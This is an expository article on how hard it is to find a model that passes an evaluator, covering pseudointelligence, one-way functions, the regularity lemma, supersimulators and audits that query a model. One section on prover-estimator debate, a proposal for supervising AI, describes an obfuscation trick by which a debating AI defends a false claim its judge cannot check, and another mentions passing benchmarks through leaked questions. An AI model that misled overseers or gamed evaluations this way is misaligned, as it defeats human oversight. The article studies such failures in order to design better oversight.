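# The computational cost of finding a model that passes an evaluator

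## Models, evaluators and the learners that produce them

An evaluator is a procedure that asks a machine questions and decides from the answers whether the machine behaves as it should. Examples include a benchmark for language models and the judge in a Turing test, who converses with a hidden partner and must say whether it is a human or a machine. Proving that some model would pass an evaluator does not show how much computation it would take to find that model. In some cases a passing model provably exists, but computer scientists have strong reasons, though no proof, to think that no procedure could find it in a reasonable time.

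A passing model can be simple but hard to find, as a very large Sudoku puzzle shows. Suppose the evaluator gives the model the puzzle and accepts a filled grid if every row, column and box obeys the rules. If the puzzle has a solution, a program that prints the finished grid will pass, but writing that program requires solving the puzzle first. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) also uses Sudoku to contrast checking a completed puzzle, which takes seconds, with finding the solution, which can be painstaking.

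Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) gave the problem a general form in *Pseudointelligence*, a paper on evaluating language models. They argue that a claim of intelligence has meaning only relative to a stated evaluator. They took the idea from pseudorandomness, which cryptographers developed in the early 1980s.

### Pseudorandomness

Tessa tosses a coin and Obi calls it to decide who goes first in a game. If Obi has only his eyesight to go on, the toss is fair. If he also has sensors that measure the initial conditions of the toss, and a computer that can do complicated calculations in a millisecond, he can easily call the coin correctly and the toss is no longer fair. The coin is the same in both cases, so whether the toss is random depends on what the observer can measure and compute.

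The formal version compares two sources of data. Let P be a distribution over a finite set, let U be the uniform distribution over the same set, and let D be a class of distinguishers, meaning procedures that look at one item and accept or reject it. P is ε-pseudorandom against D if, for every d in D,

|Pr[d accepts an item from P] − Pr[d accepts an item from U]| < ε.

Whether strings are pseudorandom depends on the class of observers. In one example, the first 999 bits of each 1,000-bit string are coin flips, and the last bit makes the number of ones even. An observer who reads at most 999 of the bits sees perfectly random data, so the gap is zero. An observer who counts all the ones and accepts when the count is even accepts these strings every time and truly random strings half the time, so the gap is 1/2.

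### The framework

Intelligence has no standard mathematical definition to play the role that the uniform distribution plays for randomness. Murty and colleagues instead use a target μ, which they call a "capability". It is a distribution over pairs of a question x and an acceptable answer y. A model g is any map from questions to answers, possibly a randomized one. For a given question x, μ(x) is a random draw from the acceptable answers, so one can question the target exactly as one would question a model.

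The evaluator e sees only the outside of whatever it questions. It asks r questions, one per round, and each question may depend on the answers so far. Then it accepts or rejects. How well e tells the model from the target is the distinction,

dist_e(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|,

and the model passes at level ε if the distinction is at most ε.

The simplest evaluator in the paper is a static dataset. It stores samples of the target as question-answer pairs (x, y), picks one at random, poses x, and accepts if the answer is exactly y. If each question has one right answer, the evaluator always accepts the target. A model that answers 97% of the stored questions correctly has a 0.97 probability of being accepted. The distinction between the two is 0.03, so the model passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.01.

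When questions have several acceptable answers, a model can score higher than the target and still fail, because passing in this framework means resembling the target. Suppose the target answers every question with "A" six times in ten and "B" four times in ten, and the stored answers have the same proportions. The evaluator e accepts the target with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and accepts a model that always answers "A" with probability 0.6. These probabilities differ by 0.08, so at ε = 0.05 the model fails because e accepts it too often.

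So far the model and the evaluator are simply there. Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as an ability to learn various capabilities, not as the possession of one, and so their definition applies to the procedure that produces the model. The model learner L_G takes m samples of the target and outputs a model g from a class G. The evaluator learner L_E takes n separate samples of the same target and outputs an evaluator e from a class E, aimed at that target in particular. Given a class M of possible targets, the model learner is "pseudointelligent" against the evaluator learner if, for every target μ in M and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,

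Pr[dist_e(g, μ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where g comes from L_G on m(ε, δ) samples and e comes from L_E on n(ε, δ) samples. The probability runs over the draw of the samples and over any randomness in the learners, the model and the evaluator. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the requirement is this: if one repeats the whole process many times, drawing fresh samples and training both sides anew, then in at least 99% of the repetitions the evaluator's acceptance rates for the model and for the target lie within five percentage points of each other. The numbers m and n depend on ε and δ, and so does the number of rounds r.

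Two features of the definition matter for what follows. One learner has to cope with every target in M, so nobody can satisfy the definition by wiring in the answers to a single target, unless M contains only that one. And the samples on the two sides are independent. If the model learner could see the pairs that a static dataset stores, it could memorize them and pass without having learned anything else, which is what happens when benchmark questions leak into training data. (For the same reason the authors do not accept self-evaluation as evidence when the evaluator comes straight out of the trained model.)

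A learner can also satisfy the definition trivially. An evaluator that accepts everything has a distinction of zero for every model, so every learner is pseudointelligent against it. How much a pass shows therefore depends on the evaluator, which raises the question of resources.

### Four resources

Murty and colleagues list the axes along which one can compare the two sides:

| Resource | Model side | Evaluator side |
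|---|---|---|
| Samples | m samples of the target | n separate samples of the target |
| Expressivity | how rich the class G of possible models is | how rich the class E of possible evaluators is |
| Compute for training | the work L_G does to arrive at g | the work L_E does to arrive at e |
| Compute for answering and questioning | the work of producing each answer g(x) | the work of choosing each next question and reaching a verdict |

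A crude measure of a class's expressivity is the logarithm of the number of its members, which is the number of bits needed to name one of them. Learning theory has finer measures for classes of models, including infinite classes. According to the paper, such measures have yet to be developed for classes of evaluators.

The distinction between expressivity and training compute is central here. Expressivity, as Murty and colleagues remark, concerns only whether G contains a model that the evaluator cannot tell from the target, not how to find that model. Finding it takes compute, so the outcome of the evaluation depends partly on how much compute each learner has. Enlarging G can add passing models but cannot remove any, and it also adds candidates to search. Suppose G consists of all programs 1,000 bits long. A learner that can test candidates could in principle find a passing program, if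 there is one, by trying them all, but this would take up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, a number with 302 digits.

Compute for answering needs its own row because work can move from training to answering. For the Sudoku evaluator, a learner could skip the search and output a program that tries every possible grid when the question arrives. That program is trivial to find and would pass, but it would take an astronomically long time to answer. Any claim that finding a passing model is infeasible must therefore limit the running time of both the learner and the model. Samples can also substitute for compute. A single sample of the Sudoku target is a solved puzzle, so a learner that receives it doesn't need to search.

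The paper uses its list to recommend that whoever puts more resources into developing models should also put more into evaluating them. This is sensible advice, but no theorem in the paper supports it. The paper motivates and defines the notion and leaves deeper analysis, such as provable bounds that compare m with n, to future work. It also proves nothing about how hard it is to find a passing model.

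### What the model learner knows about the evaluator

The difficulty of the search depends greatly on what information the model learner has about the evaluator. Three situations are common.

**Its code is known.** The learner can read the evaluator's code, use what it finds there, and run the evaluator on any candidate. If the evaluator is a static dataset, its code contains the stored answers, so a lookup table will pass. Reading the Sudoku evaluator's code helps very little, because it contains only the puzzle and the rules. Generative adversarial networks are close to this case. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, explains that one network generates data while another, the discriminator, learns to tell the generated data from real data, and training alternates between updating the two. The generator's updates use the discriminator's internal parameters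 as well as its verdicts, though the discriminator also keeps changing.

**The learner sees only verdicts.** It can submit a model and observe whether the evaluator accepts it, but it gets no other information from the evaluator. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training language models on mathematics and code, works this way when the model is told only whether its output was correct. Verdicts alone can provide very little information. If the evaluator accepts a single 100-bit password chosen at random, and the learner has no samples of the target, then a million attempts succeed with probability at most a million in 2¹⁰⁰. This bound needs no unproven assumption, because the learner has no other information about the password.

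**Only the evaluator's class is known.** The model learner is given the class of evaluators, and perhaps even the procedure that will produce the evaluator, but not the evaluator itself. The definition of pseudointelligence is an example. L_E is part of the set-up, but the evaluator it outputs depends on n samples that the model learner does not receive. The model therefore has to pass every evaluator in the class, or at least nearly all of those that L_E is likely to produce.

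A learner that has the evaluator's code can always do at least as well as one that receives only its verdicts, provided it has enough compute to run the code, because it can then produce the verdicts itself.

### Efficient computation and one-way functions

Calling a search infeasible requires a standard of feasibility, and the usual one in computer science is polynomial time. By this standard, a procedure is efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. A procedure that takes n² steps is efficient, and needs 10,000 steps when n = 100. A procedure that takes 2ⁿ steps is inefficient, and when n = 100 a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish it. Because the standard describes growth, it can mislead about problems of a particular size. A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial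 but is useless in practice.

P is the class of problems that an efficient procedure can solve, and NP is the class of problems for which an efficient procedure can check a proposed solution. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether the two classes are the same. It was still unsolved at the end of November 2026, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026).

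A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to undo. An efficient procedure computes f(x) from x, but no efficient procedure, given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f sends to the same value. ("Negligible" means smaller than one over any polynomial in the input length, once the input is long enough.) The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. It is easy to work out on paper that 1,009 × 2,003 = 2,021,027. Recovering the factors from 2,021,027 takes longer, and for products with many hundreds of digits nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers. The inputs have to be primes because the function must be hard to undo on typical inputs, and the product of two random whole numbers is even three times out of four, which makes 2 an easy factor to find.

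Other parts of learning theory have a similar gap between judging and producing. In the work of Michael Kearns and colleagues on learning distributions, which Tewari reviews, an "evaluator" is a program that computes the probability of an outcome, and a "generator" is a program that produces outcomes. This is not an evaluator in the sense of *Pseudointelligence*, because it does not query a model or decide whether the model passes. But Moni Naor constructed a class of distributions for which one can efficiently compute the probability of any outcome from public information, while producing new valid outcomes requires inverting a cryptographic function, which researchers believe is intractable without a secret key.

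A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each value of a short secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish the function from one picked at random from all possible functions, even if it can request the function's value at any points it chooses. For example, suppose the key is 128 bits long and the function answers yes or no to any 128-bit question. To an observer without the key, the answers to a million different questions look like a million coin flips, although repeating a question always gives the same answer. The key selects one of only 2¹²⁸ functions, out of the 2 to the power 2¹²⁸ that exist. An observer with unlimited time could detect the pattern by trying every key, so the guarantee covers only efficient observers.

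In the framework's terms, the random function is the target, the keyed function is the model, and the distinction between them is negligible for every efficient evaluator. Unlike in the framework, the probabilities here also average over the choice of the key and of the random function. This averaging is necessary because, for any fixed key, an evaluator with that key written into its code could tell the two functions apart.

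### Assumed, not proved

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The functions in use today are candidates that have withstood attempts to break them, which can be weak evidence of security. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) reports that Lewis Carroll declared the Vigenère cipher unbreakable in 1868, five years after a German officer had broken it.

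If one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom functions, as *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) sets out, along with digital signatures and much else. Conversely, the security of almost any cryptographic scheme implies that one-way functions exist, as explained in *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025), which studies the weakest assumption that cryptography needs. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P differs from NP. Inverting an efficiently computable function is a problem whose solutions are easy to check, so if P equalled NP, every such function would be easy to invert. The converse is not known, so P could differ from NP even if one-way functions do not exist. Their existence is still a standard assumption and a widely held conjecture, as *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation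 for Making Things Up* (2026) notes.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture from 1999 that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Hundreds of papers had built on the conjecture. OpenAI's proof had passed a mechanical check but had not been independently reviewed when Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* covered it. The algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Ryan Williams of MIT asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) relays his account that the company had checked and was reasonably confident that the result broke nothing.

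There are also rumours that AI laboratories are holding back cryptographic results. Axios quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as "virtually certain" of this, while The Block calls the talk of advances in factoring unsubstantiated. None of this refutes the existence of one-way functions, and a fast factoring method would rule out one candidate but not the others. These reports are still a reason to read the hardness results that rest on cryptography as conditional statements of the form "if one-way functions exist, then no efficient learner can find this model".

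Even a proof that P equals NP might not provide a fast way to search, because it could show that an efficient algorithm exists without showing how to build it. Donald Knuth, whom analysts at the brokerage K33 cite in The Block's report, has long argued that P may equal NP and that proving it might be of little use.

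## Why a model that passes exists, and how large it must be

If nothing limits a model's size, a passing model always exists. A table that lists how the target answers every possible question has a distinction of zero from the target, so it passes any evaluator. For questions 100 bits long, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, far too many to store. The useful results therefore concern small models. Some of their proofs also show how to build the model, while others, like the proof of P = NP that Knuth imagines, leave open how to find it.

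### Replaying stored samples

The simplest way to imitate a target is to store samples of it and return one at random when asked for an example. We can test this method against evaluators that accept or reject a single question-answer pair. These evaluators don't choose the question, so the model must generate both the question and the answer.

Suppose an evaluator e accepts a pair from the target with probability a. On a list of N independent samples, the share of pairs that e accepts will probably be close to a. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, puts the probability that the two differ by more than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2Nε²). The list has to pass a whole class E of evaluators. The probability that at least one of them sees a gap larger than ε is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 2|E|·exp(−2Nε²). (Mathematicians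 call this step the union bound.) The sum is at most δ when

N ≥ ln(2|E|/δ) / (2ε²).

Let E contain every evaluator that can be written in 100 bits, so that |E| = 2¹⁰⁰, and take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The logarithm is about 74.6, and dividing it by 0.005 gives roughly 14,900. A list of that many samples has at least a 99% chance of passing all 2¹⁰⁰ evaluators at once. About 14,000 samples are enough to prove that some passing list exists, because that only requires a failure probability below 1. The other 900 bring the failure probability of a randomly drawn list down to at most 1%.

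The existence proof also gives a way to build the model that takes little compute, which is to draw the samples and store them. N grows with the logarithm of |E|, so passing evaluators that take a million bits to write down requires about 139 million samples. N doesn't depend on the evaluators' running time, so the list passes even evaluators that run for longer than the age of the universe. The argument needs no unproven assumption, but the evaluators must be chosen without seeing the list. An evaluator that has the list can accept exactly the pairs on it, and will then always accept the model and almost never accept the target. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* (Arora et al., 2017) applied this reasoning to generative adversarial networks, where a generator that has memorized a modest number of images can pass a discriminator of limited size.

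The trick fails when the evaluator takes several draws. Suppose the target has so many possible pairs that it almost never repeats one, and the evaluator accepts if it sees no repeat. A list of 14,900 pairs has about an even chance of producing a repeat within 144 draws, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has about an even chance of a shared birthday. The evaluator therefore accepts the target nearly always and the model about half the time. With a longer list, the evaluator needs more draws before a repeat becomes likely. The chance of a repeat in r draws from a list of N pairs is at most r²/(2N), so a list of about 207,000 pairs is enough to keep it below 0.05 for 144 draws.

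No list of practical length helps when the evaluator picks its questions at random. For a 100-bit question, the chance that it is on the list is about 14,900 in 2¹⁰⁰. The model will almost certainly have to guess, and it needs a way to answer questions it hasn't been shown in order to pass.

### The regularity lemma

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved in 2009 that small models can pass on new questions too, however complicated the target is. Their result is called the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. They measure a model's size by the number of logic gates in its circuit, a fixed network of gates that turns an input of n bits into an output.

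In the simplest version of the lemma, a question x is a random string of n bits and the answer is yes or no. Write p\*(x) for the probability that the target answers yes to x, and p(x) for the probability that the model does. The evaluator receives one random question together with an answer, which comes either from the target or from the model, and accepts or rejects the pair. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, restate the lemma for this setting:

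For every target, every size s and every ε > 0, there is a model of size O(s/ε²) that passes, at level ε, every evaluator of size at most s.

O(s/ε²) means at most a constant times s/ε², where the constant does not depend on the target. So the bound holds no matter how large a circuit must be to compute the target exactly.

The passing model has a simple form. For an evaluator e, let e(x, yes) be 1 if e accepts the question x with the answer yes and 0 if it rejects, and define e(x, no) in the same way. The evaluator can tell the two sources apart only through the difference f(x) = e(x, yes) − e(x, no), because where f(x) is zero the answer makes no difference to its verdict. A line of algebra gives its distinction as

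|average over x of f(x)·(p\*(x) − p(x))|.

A model therefore passes if its errors, p\*(x) − p(x), are nearly uncorrelated with every such test f. This property is multiaccuracy. By the lemma, one can achieve it with

p(x) = ε·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_T(x)), clipped to lie between 0 and 1,

where each fᵢ is a test from the class or the negative of one, and the number of tests T is O(1/ε²).

For example, suppose the target answers yes to 80% of the questions that begin with a 1 and to 30% of those that begin with a 0, and that no test in the class detects any further pattern. Let ε = 0.1. One test in the class is the constant 1, which comes from the evaluator that accepts whenever the answer is yes. Another equals 1 if the question begins with a 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding three copies of the first test and five of the second, each multiplied by ε, gives 0.3 for questions that begin with a 0 and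 0.8 for questions that begin with a 1. A model that answers yes with these probabilities passes, even if the target follows an intricate rule that determines every answer.

Such a model can be badly wrong about individual questions. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) considers a target that always answers yes to half of the questions and no to the other half, where no efficient observer can guess which half a question belongs to. A model that gives yes a probability of 1/2 on every question then passes. Its predictions contain no information about how the target will answer any particular question, but the evaluators cannot show this from the answers.

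A game between a tester and a modeller shows why a passing model exists for every target. *Generative Models of Huge Objects* (Hu, Livni-Navon and Reingold, 2023) links results of this kind to the min-max theorems of game theory. The tester picks a test f or its negative, the modeller picks a model p, and the tester wins the average of f(x)·(p\*(x) − p(x)). Suppose the tester must first announce the odds with which she will pick each test, and let F(x) be the average of the tests under those odds. The modeller can respond by setting p(x) to 1 where F(x) is positive and to 0 elsewhere. Because p\*(x) lies between 0 and 1, F(x)·(p\*(x) − p(x)) is then never positive, so the tester wins at most zero. By the min-max theorem, the modeller can also choose a mixture of models before the tester moves that holds her to at most zero whichever test she picks. That mixture passes every evaluator in the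 class.

This argument gives no practical way to compute the mixture, because the payoffs depend on p\*(x) for all 2ⁿ questions. The lemma as stated also proves only existence. A procedure can find the tests in the clipped sum one at a time by repeatedly searching for a test that still separates the current model from the target, but the amount of computation this takes depends on how hard the search is.

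The size bound follows from the form of the model. At ε = 0.05, the number of tests in the sum is about 400 times a constant, and each test is at most about as large as an evaluator, so the model is larger than the evaluators it has to pass. Dwork and Tankala report a later result that any construction using the tests only as black boxes must call them on the order of 1/ε² times, which limits how far the bound can be improved.

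More questions require a larger model. Suppose an evaluator sees r random questions with their answers, and we replace the target's answers one at a time with the model's. Each replacement changes the probability of acceptance by at most the single-question distinction, so r replacements change it by at most r times as much. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) uses a hybrid argument of this kind. To stay within 0.05 over 144 questions, the model needs a single-question distinction of about 0.00035, and the sum then has about 8.3 million tests, again times a constant. That is a large number of tests, but it grows only with the square of r, and the model also works on questions that nobody has asked before.

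### An estimator that exists but that nobody can compute

Research on debate gives the clearest example of showing that a passing model exists without giving a procedure for finding it. Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for humans to judge. Two systems argue about an answer, and a human rules only on a small point at the end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a prover, Alice, splits a claim into q subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob got wrong, and the debate moves to it. She earns points for predicting the direction of his errors.

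The design is meant to counter a trick that defeated earlier kinds of debate. Suppose the debaters are asked whether a large number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that it is not prime. Alice claims that it is prime anyway, and splits her claim into ten subclaims, each stating that one range of numbers contains no factor. At least one subclaim is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, which means inverting the standard candidate for a one-way function. In the new version, Bob can give each subclaim a one-in-ten chance of being false. If Alice cannot locate the flaw either, she will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob's probability is off by only 0.1, so her reward is small.

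Here the true answers to the subclaims are the target, and Bob is the model. The evaluators are small circuits that may consult Alice. If no evaluator can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers on average, Alice cannot exploit his errors. The question is whether Bob must be much more powerful than Alice to pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that he does not, using a method called online gradient descent. Bob starts by giving the same probability to each of the 2^q combinations. Whenever an evaluator can separate his current probabilities from the truth by ε or more, he shifts them in the direction that evaluator indicates, then adjusts them so that they are valid probabilities again. After at most O(2^q/ε²) shifts, no evaluator can separate them by that much. The final Bob is a circuit that repeats the same sequence of shifts for any input. Its size is O(2^(2q)/ε²), counting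 each consultation of an evaluator as one step, which is a constant times 25,600 for three subclaims and ε = 0.05. For a whole debate of d rounds on inputs of n bits, the bound is O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where η is the extra reward that Alice may still gain. Because of the factor 2^(3q), q has to stay small.

But each shift depends on a comparison between Bob's probabilities and the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the procedure "cannot be run", because finding the truth takes exponential compute. Bob is small because the finished circuit needs only the list of shifts, which specifies which evaluator to consult at each step and in which direction to move. Anyone who received that list could run Bob with little compute, but writing it with this method requires first answering the questions being debated. In many learning problems, one could instead estimate the needed averages from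 examples with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can supply.

The proof that a passing Bob exists provides no way of finding one, but finding one may still be feasible. In the example of the ten ranges, a good Bob is obvious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Alice and Bob against each other, with several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best response. Their theorem about the outcome of a debate applies if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob's response is nearly the best available. The existence proof does not show that training reaches such an equilibrium, so this has to be assumed.

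A learner can also be efficient when the proof that it succeeds relies on a model that nobody knows how to find efficiently. Hu and colleagues study how to imitate a graph that is too large to read, such as the links between all the pages on the web. Each of their evaluators receives a random link and checks whether it runs from one given set of points to another. They prove that if the graph has relatively few links and no densely connected parts, there is a dense graph that these evaluators cannot tell from it. Their proof gives no efficient way to find the dense graph, because it partitions the points in a way for which no efficient algorithm is available. They still obtain an efficient learner, which uses random links from the original graph and a subroutine that finds useful tests. The learner never has to produce the dense graph, which is used only in the proof that the learner succeeds.

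### Why the model cannot be much smaller than the evaluators

The models in the regularity lemma are larger than the evaluators they pass. This is nearly unavoidable for a single, arbitrary target. Hu and colleagues prove it without any unproven assumption, using an argument from a remark in the 2009 paper.

The proof is by counting. A circuit with W gates takes on the order of W·log W bits to write down, so there are at most 2^(O(W·log W)) models of size W. Suppose the target is drawn at random from a family of functions whose answers to any K different questions behave like K independent coin flips, where K is a large multiple of W·log W. Polynomials with K random coefficients provide such a family. Any fixed model agrees with a random member of the family on about half of the questions, and the probability that it agrees on two-thirds or more is at most 2^(−Ω(K)). If K is large enough,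 these probabilities add up to less than 1 over all models of size W. So for some target in the family, every model of size W answers fewer than two-thirds of the questions correctly.

An evaluator with this target built in can check each answer and accept if it is correct. It always accepts the target and accepts any model of size W less than two-thirds of the time, so the two acceptance probabilities differ by more than 1/3. The evaluator's size is about n·W, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a model must therefore be at least about 1/n the size of the evaluators it passes. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model has to be comparable to the evaluators or stronger.

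If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom functions pass efficient evaluators that run far longer than the functions themselves take. This does not contradict the previous point, because the evaluator is fixed before the target is drawn at random and so cannot have the target's answers built in. When the target is one particular function, there is an evaluator that has its answers built in. The evaluator learner in *Pseudointelligence* is closer to this second case, because it aims at one particular target. It may still fail to find the evaluator that the counting proof shows to exist, just as a search for a model may fail even when a passing model exists.

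Allowing evaluators to choose their questions can make the model learner's task impossible. Hu and colleagues consider one simple evaluator for each question, which asks that question and accepts if the answer is yes. Suppose the target always gives the same answer to the same question. To pass all these evaluators at any ε below 1/2, the model must be more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one on every question. If the learner leaves even one question unasked, the target's answer to it could be either yes or no, so in the worst case the learner must ask all 2ⁿ questions to succeed more than half the time. A passing model exists and each evaluator is trivial, but the learner cannot gather enough information to find the model, even with unlimited compute.

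### Evaluators that can inspect the model

So far the evaluator has judged answers without any other view of the model that may have produced them. Dwork and colleagues ask what changes when it can inspect the model as well. They imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. The outcomes are either what really happened or random draws according to the program's predictions, and the board has to tell which. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to the program and prove an upper bound on the size of a passing model for each:

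| What the board can see, besides files and outcomes | Size of model that is enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | O(s/ε²) |
| The program's prediction for each patient in the files | O(s/ε²) |
| Its predictions for up to q other patients of the board's choice | s·q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| The program's full code | n^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

In the first three rows, s is the size of the evaluators. In the last row, n is the length of a patient's record in bits, and the evaluators' size may be any fixed power of the combined length of the record and the code. None of the bounds depends on how complicated the real outcomes are.

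With ε = 0.1, q = 10 and every hidden constant set to 1, the bound rises from 100·s in the second row to 10¹⁰⁰·s in the third. The model has O(1/ε²) layers, each of which corrects an error that some evaluator can detect. If an evaluator queries the model ten times, a layer built from it has to contain ten copies of everything beneath it, one for each query, so the number of copies grows tenfold with each such layer.

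Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that no cleverer construction can avoid this kind of growth. Their argument uses a ladder of functions f₁, f₂, …, f_m, each harder to compute than the one before. They divide the questions into m groups, and the target answers those in group j according to f_j. The first evaluator computes f₁ itself and checks the answers in the first group. The second evaluator has too little time to compute f₂, but it could do so quickly if it had the values of f₁, and it gets those by querying the model. The third evaluator obtains values of f₂ in the same way, and so on up the ladder. Every evaluator does a modest amount of work, yet a model that passes them all has to compute f_m, the hardest function. (A passing model may still make some mistakes, so the proof also needs functions for which one can recover the correct value from answers that are only mostly right.)

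Counting cliques provides such a ladder. A k-clique in a graph is a set of k points all linked to one another. To count the k-cliques, one can query the number of (k−1)-cliques among each point's neighbours, add up the results and divide by k. Each rung therefore takes one query per point. Dwork and colleagues assume that counting k-cliques in a graph with v points takes at least about v^(αk) steps, for some constant α > 0. Under this assumption, they construct evaluators that take about v³ steps and make about v queries, such that no model much faster than v^(αk) passes all of them at ε = 1/(100k). The time a model needs therefore rises without limit as k grows, while the evaluators still take about v³ steps.

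Nobody has proved the assumption about cliques. A common argument for it is that it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If the refutations of that hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 hold up, the assumption loses this support but is not disproved. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version of the result under a milder assumption, that BPP differs from PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and BPP contains those that a randomized procedure can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Under this assumption too, polynomial-time evaluators can exist that no polynomial-time model passes. This version is weaker because ε has to shrink as the questions get longer, and because producing samples of the target may take exponential time.

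Both results concern whether fast models exist, not only how hard they are to find. When evaluators can query the model, there may be no fast model that passes. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the programs that courts use to assess the risk a defendant poses, because with the same amount of computation they can then run much stronger tests than historical predictions allow.

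### Models that pass much larger evaluators

The counting proof seems to rule out a small model that passes much larger evaluators. Dwork and Tankala nevertheless prove that every target has one, which they call a supersimulator. In the setting of random questions with yes-or-no answers, their 2026 paper states the result as follows:

For every target, whole number c and ε > 0, there is a size s between n and n^(c^(O(1/ε²))) such that some model of size at most s passes, at level ε, every evaluator of size at most s^c.

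With c = 100 and ε = 0.1, some model with s gates passes all evaluators with up to s¹⁰⁰ gates. The size s depends on the target but never exceeds n^(10³⁰⁰).

The results are compatible because they fix the size and the target in a different order. The counting proof shows that for any given size W, there is a target on which all models of size W fail, while the supersimulator theorem shows that for any given target, there is a size that works. A target on which all models of one size fail can still have another size that works for it.

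The polynomials from the counting proof are an example. No model of size W passes when one of them is the target, but a circuit of size about n·W can compute the target exactly and so passes every evaluator, however large. Evaluators that are much larger than the model but still well below size W cannot distinguish a typical polynomial of this kind from fair coin flips, so a model that flips a fair coin passes them. The evaluators can rule out every model only in a band of sizes around W.

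Every target has a good size because a model's accuracy cannot keep improving by large jumps. The best circuit of a given size is the one whose probabilities are closest to the target's, and its error is the average squared difference, which lies between 0 and 1. If an evaluator of size s^c can still separate the best circuit of size s from the target by more than ε, then adding or subtracting the evaluator's test with weight ε lowers the error by at least ε² and gives a circuit of size about s^c. As the size increases through n, n^c, n^(c²) and so on, the error can fall by ε² at most 1/ε² times. Within that many steps, we therefore reach a size s at which no evaluator of size s^c can separate the best circuit from the target by more than ε. For c = 100 and ε = 0.1, this takes at most 100 steps, so the size is at most n^(100¹⁰⁰) = n^(10²⁰⁰). The exponent of 10³⁰⁰ allows for details that this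 sketch ignores.

Supersimulators, which are models that pass evaluators larger than themselves, were implicit in the last row of the table above. An evaluator that reads a model's whole code must be larger than the model, so a model that passes such evaluators is a supersimulator. Dwork and Tankala were the first to explore what supersimulators mean for the theory of computation.

The theorem has little direct use for actual systems. A bound of n^(10³⁰⁰) is polynomial, but it exceeds any physical quantity even for n = 2. The proof also gives no practical way to find the right size, because each step requires a search through all evaluators of size s^c, whose number grows exponentially with s^c. The theorem does limit what anyone can prove about evaluation. For every target, however complicated, there is some size s at which a model with s gates passes every evaluator with s¹⁰⁰ gates, at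 least when the evaluators see only a random question and its answer.

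## Searching for a model when the evaluator is known

A small passing model exists for every target, at least when the evaluators see only random questions and their answers. But even a learner that has the evaluator's full code may be unable to find one in a reasonable time.

Many evaluators draw a fresh question x at random, receive an answer y, and run a fast test V(x, y) that outputs 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. If V accepts every answer the target gives, the distinction equals the probability that V rejects the model's answer. Passing at ε = 0.05 then means giving acceptable answers to at least 95% of fresh questions.

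### Satisfiability and typical questions

Once the question x is fixed, the test V is a circuit whose only input is y, and an acceptable answer is an input that makes the circuit output 1. Finding such an input is the circuit satisfiability problem. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every other problem in NP. If P equalled NP, a short program could pass any evaluator of this form. It would contain V, build the circuit for each question, and find an input that the circuit accepts. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) describes the usual analogy with music. If a circuit decides whether a piece is pleasing, appreciating music means running the circuit, and composing means finding an input that it accepts.

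Even if P differs from NP, passing a particular fast test may be feasible, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Every efficient procedure would fail on some circuits, but a particular evaluator has one test V and one way of drawing questions, so the circuits on which a procedure fails may rarely come up.

For example, suppose each question is a map of towns and roads, and an acceptable answer is a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-complete. But if the evaluator makes its maps by tossing a coin for each pair of towns to decide whether a road joins them, large maps almost always have many such trips, and known procedures find one quickly. Impagliazzo (1995) notes in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that an NP-complete problem can be easy on almost all instances, and that cryptography needs problems that are hard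 on typical ones.

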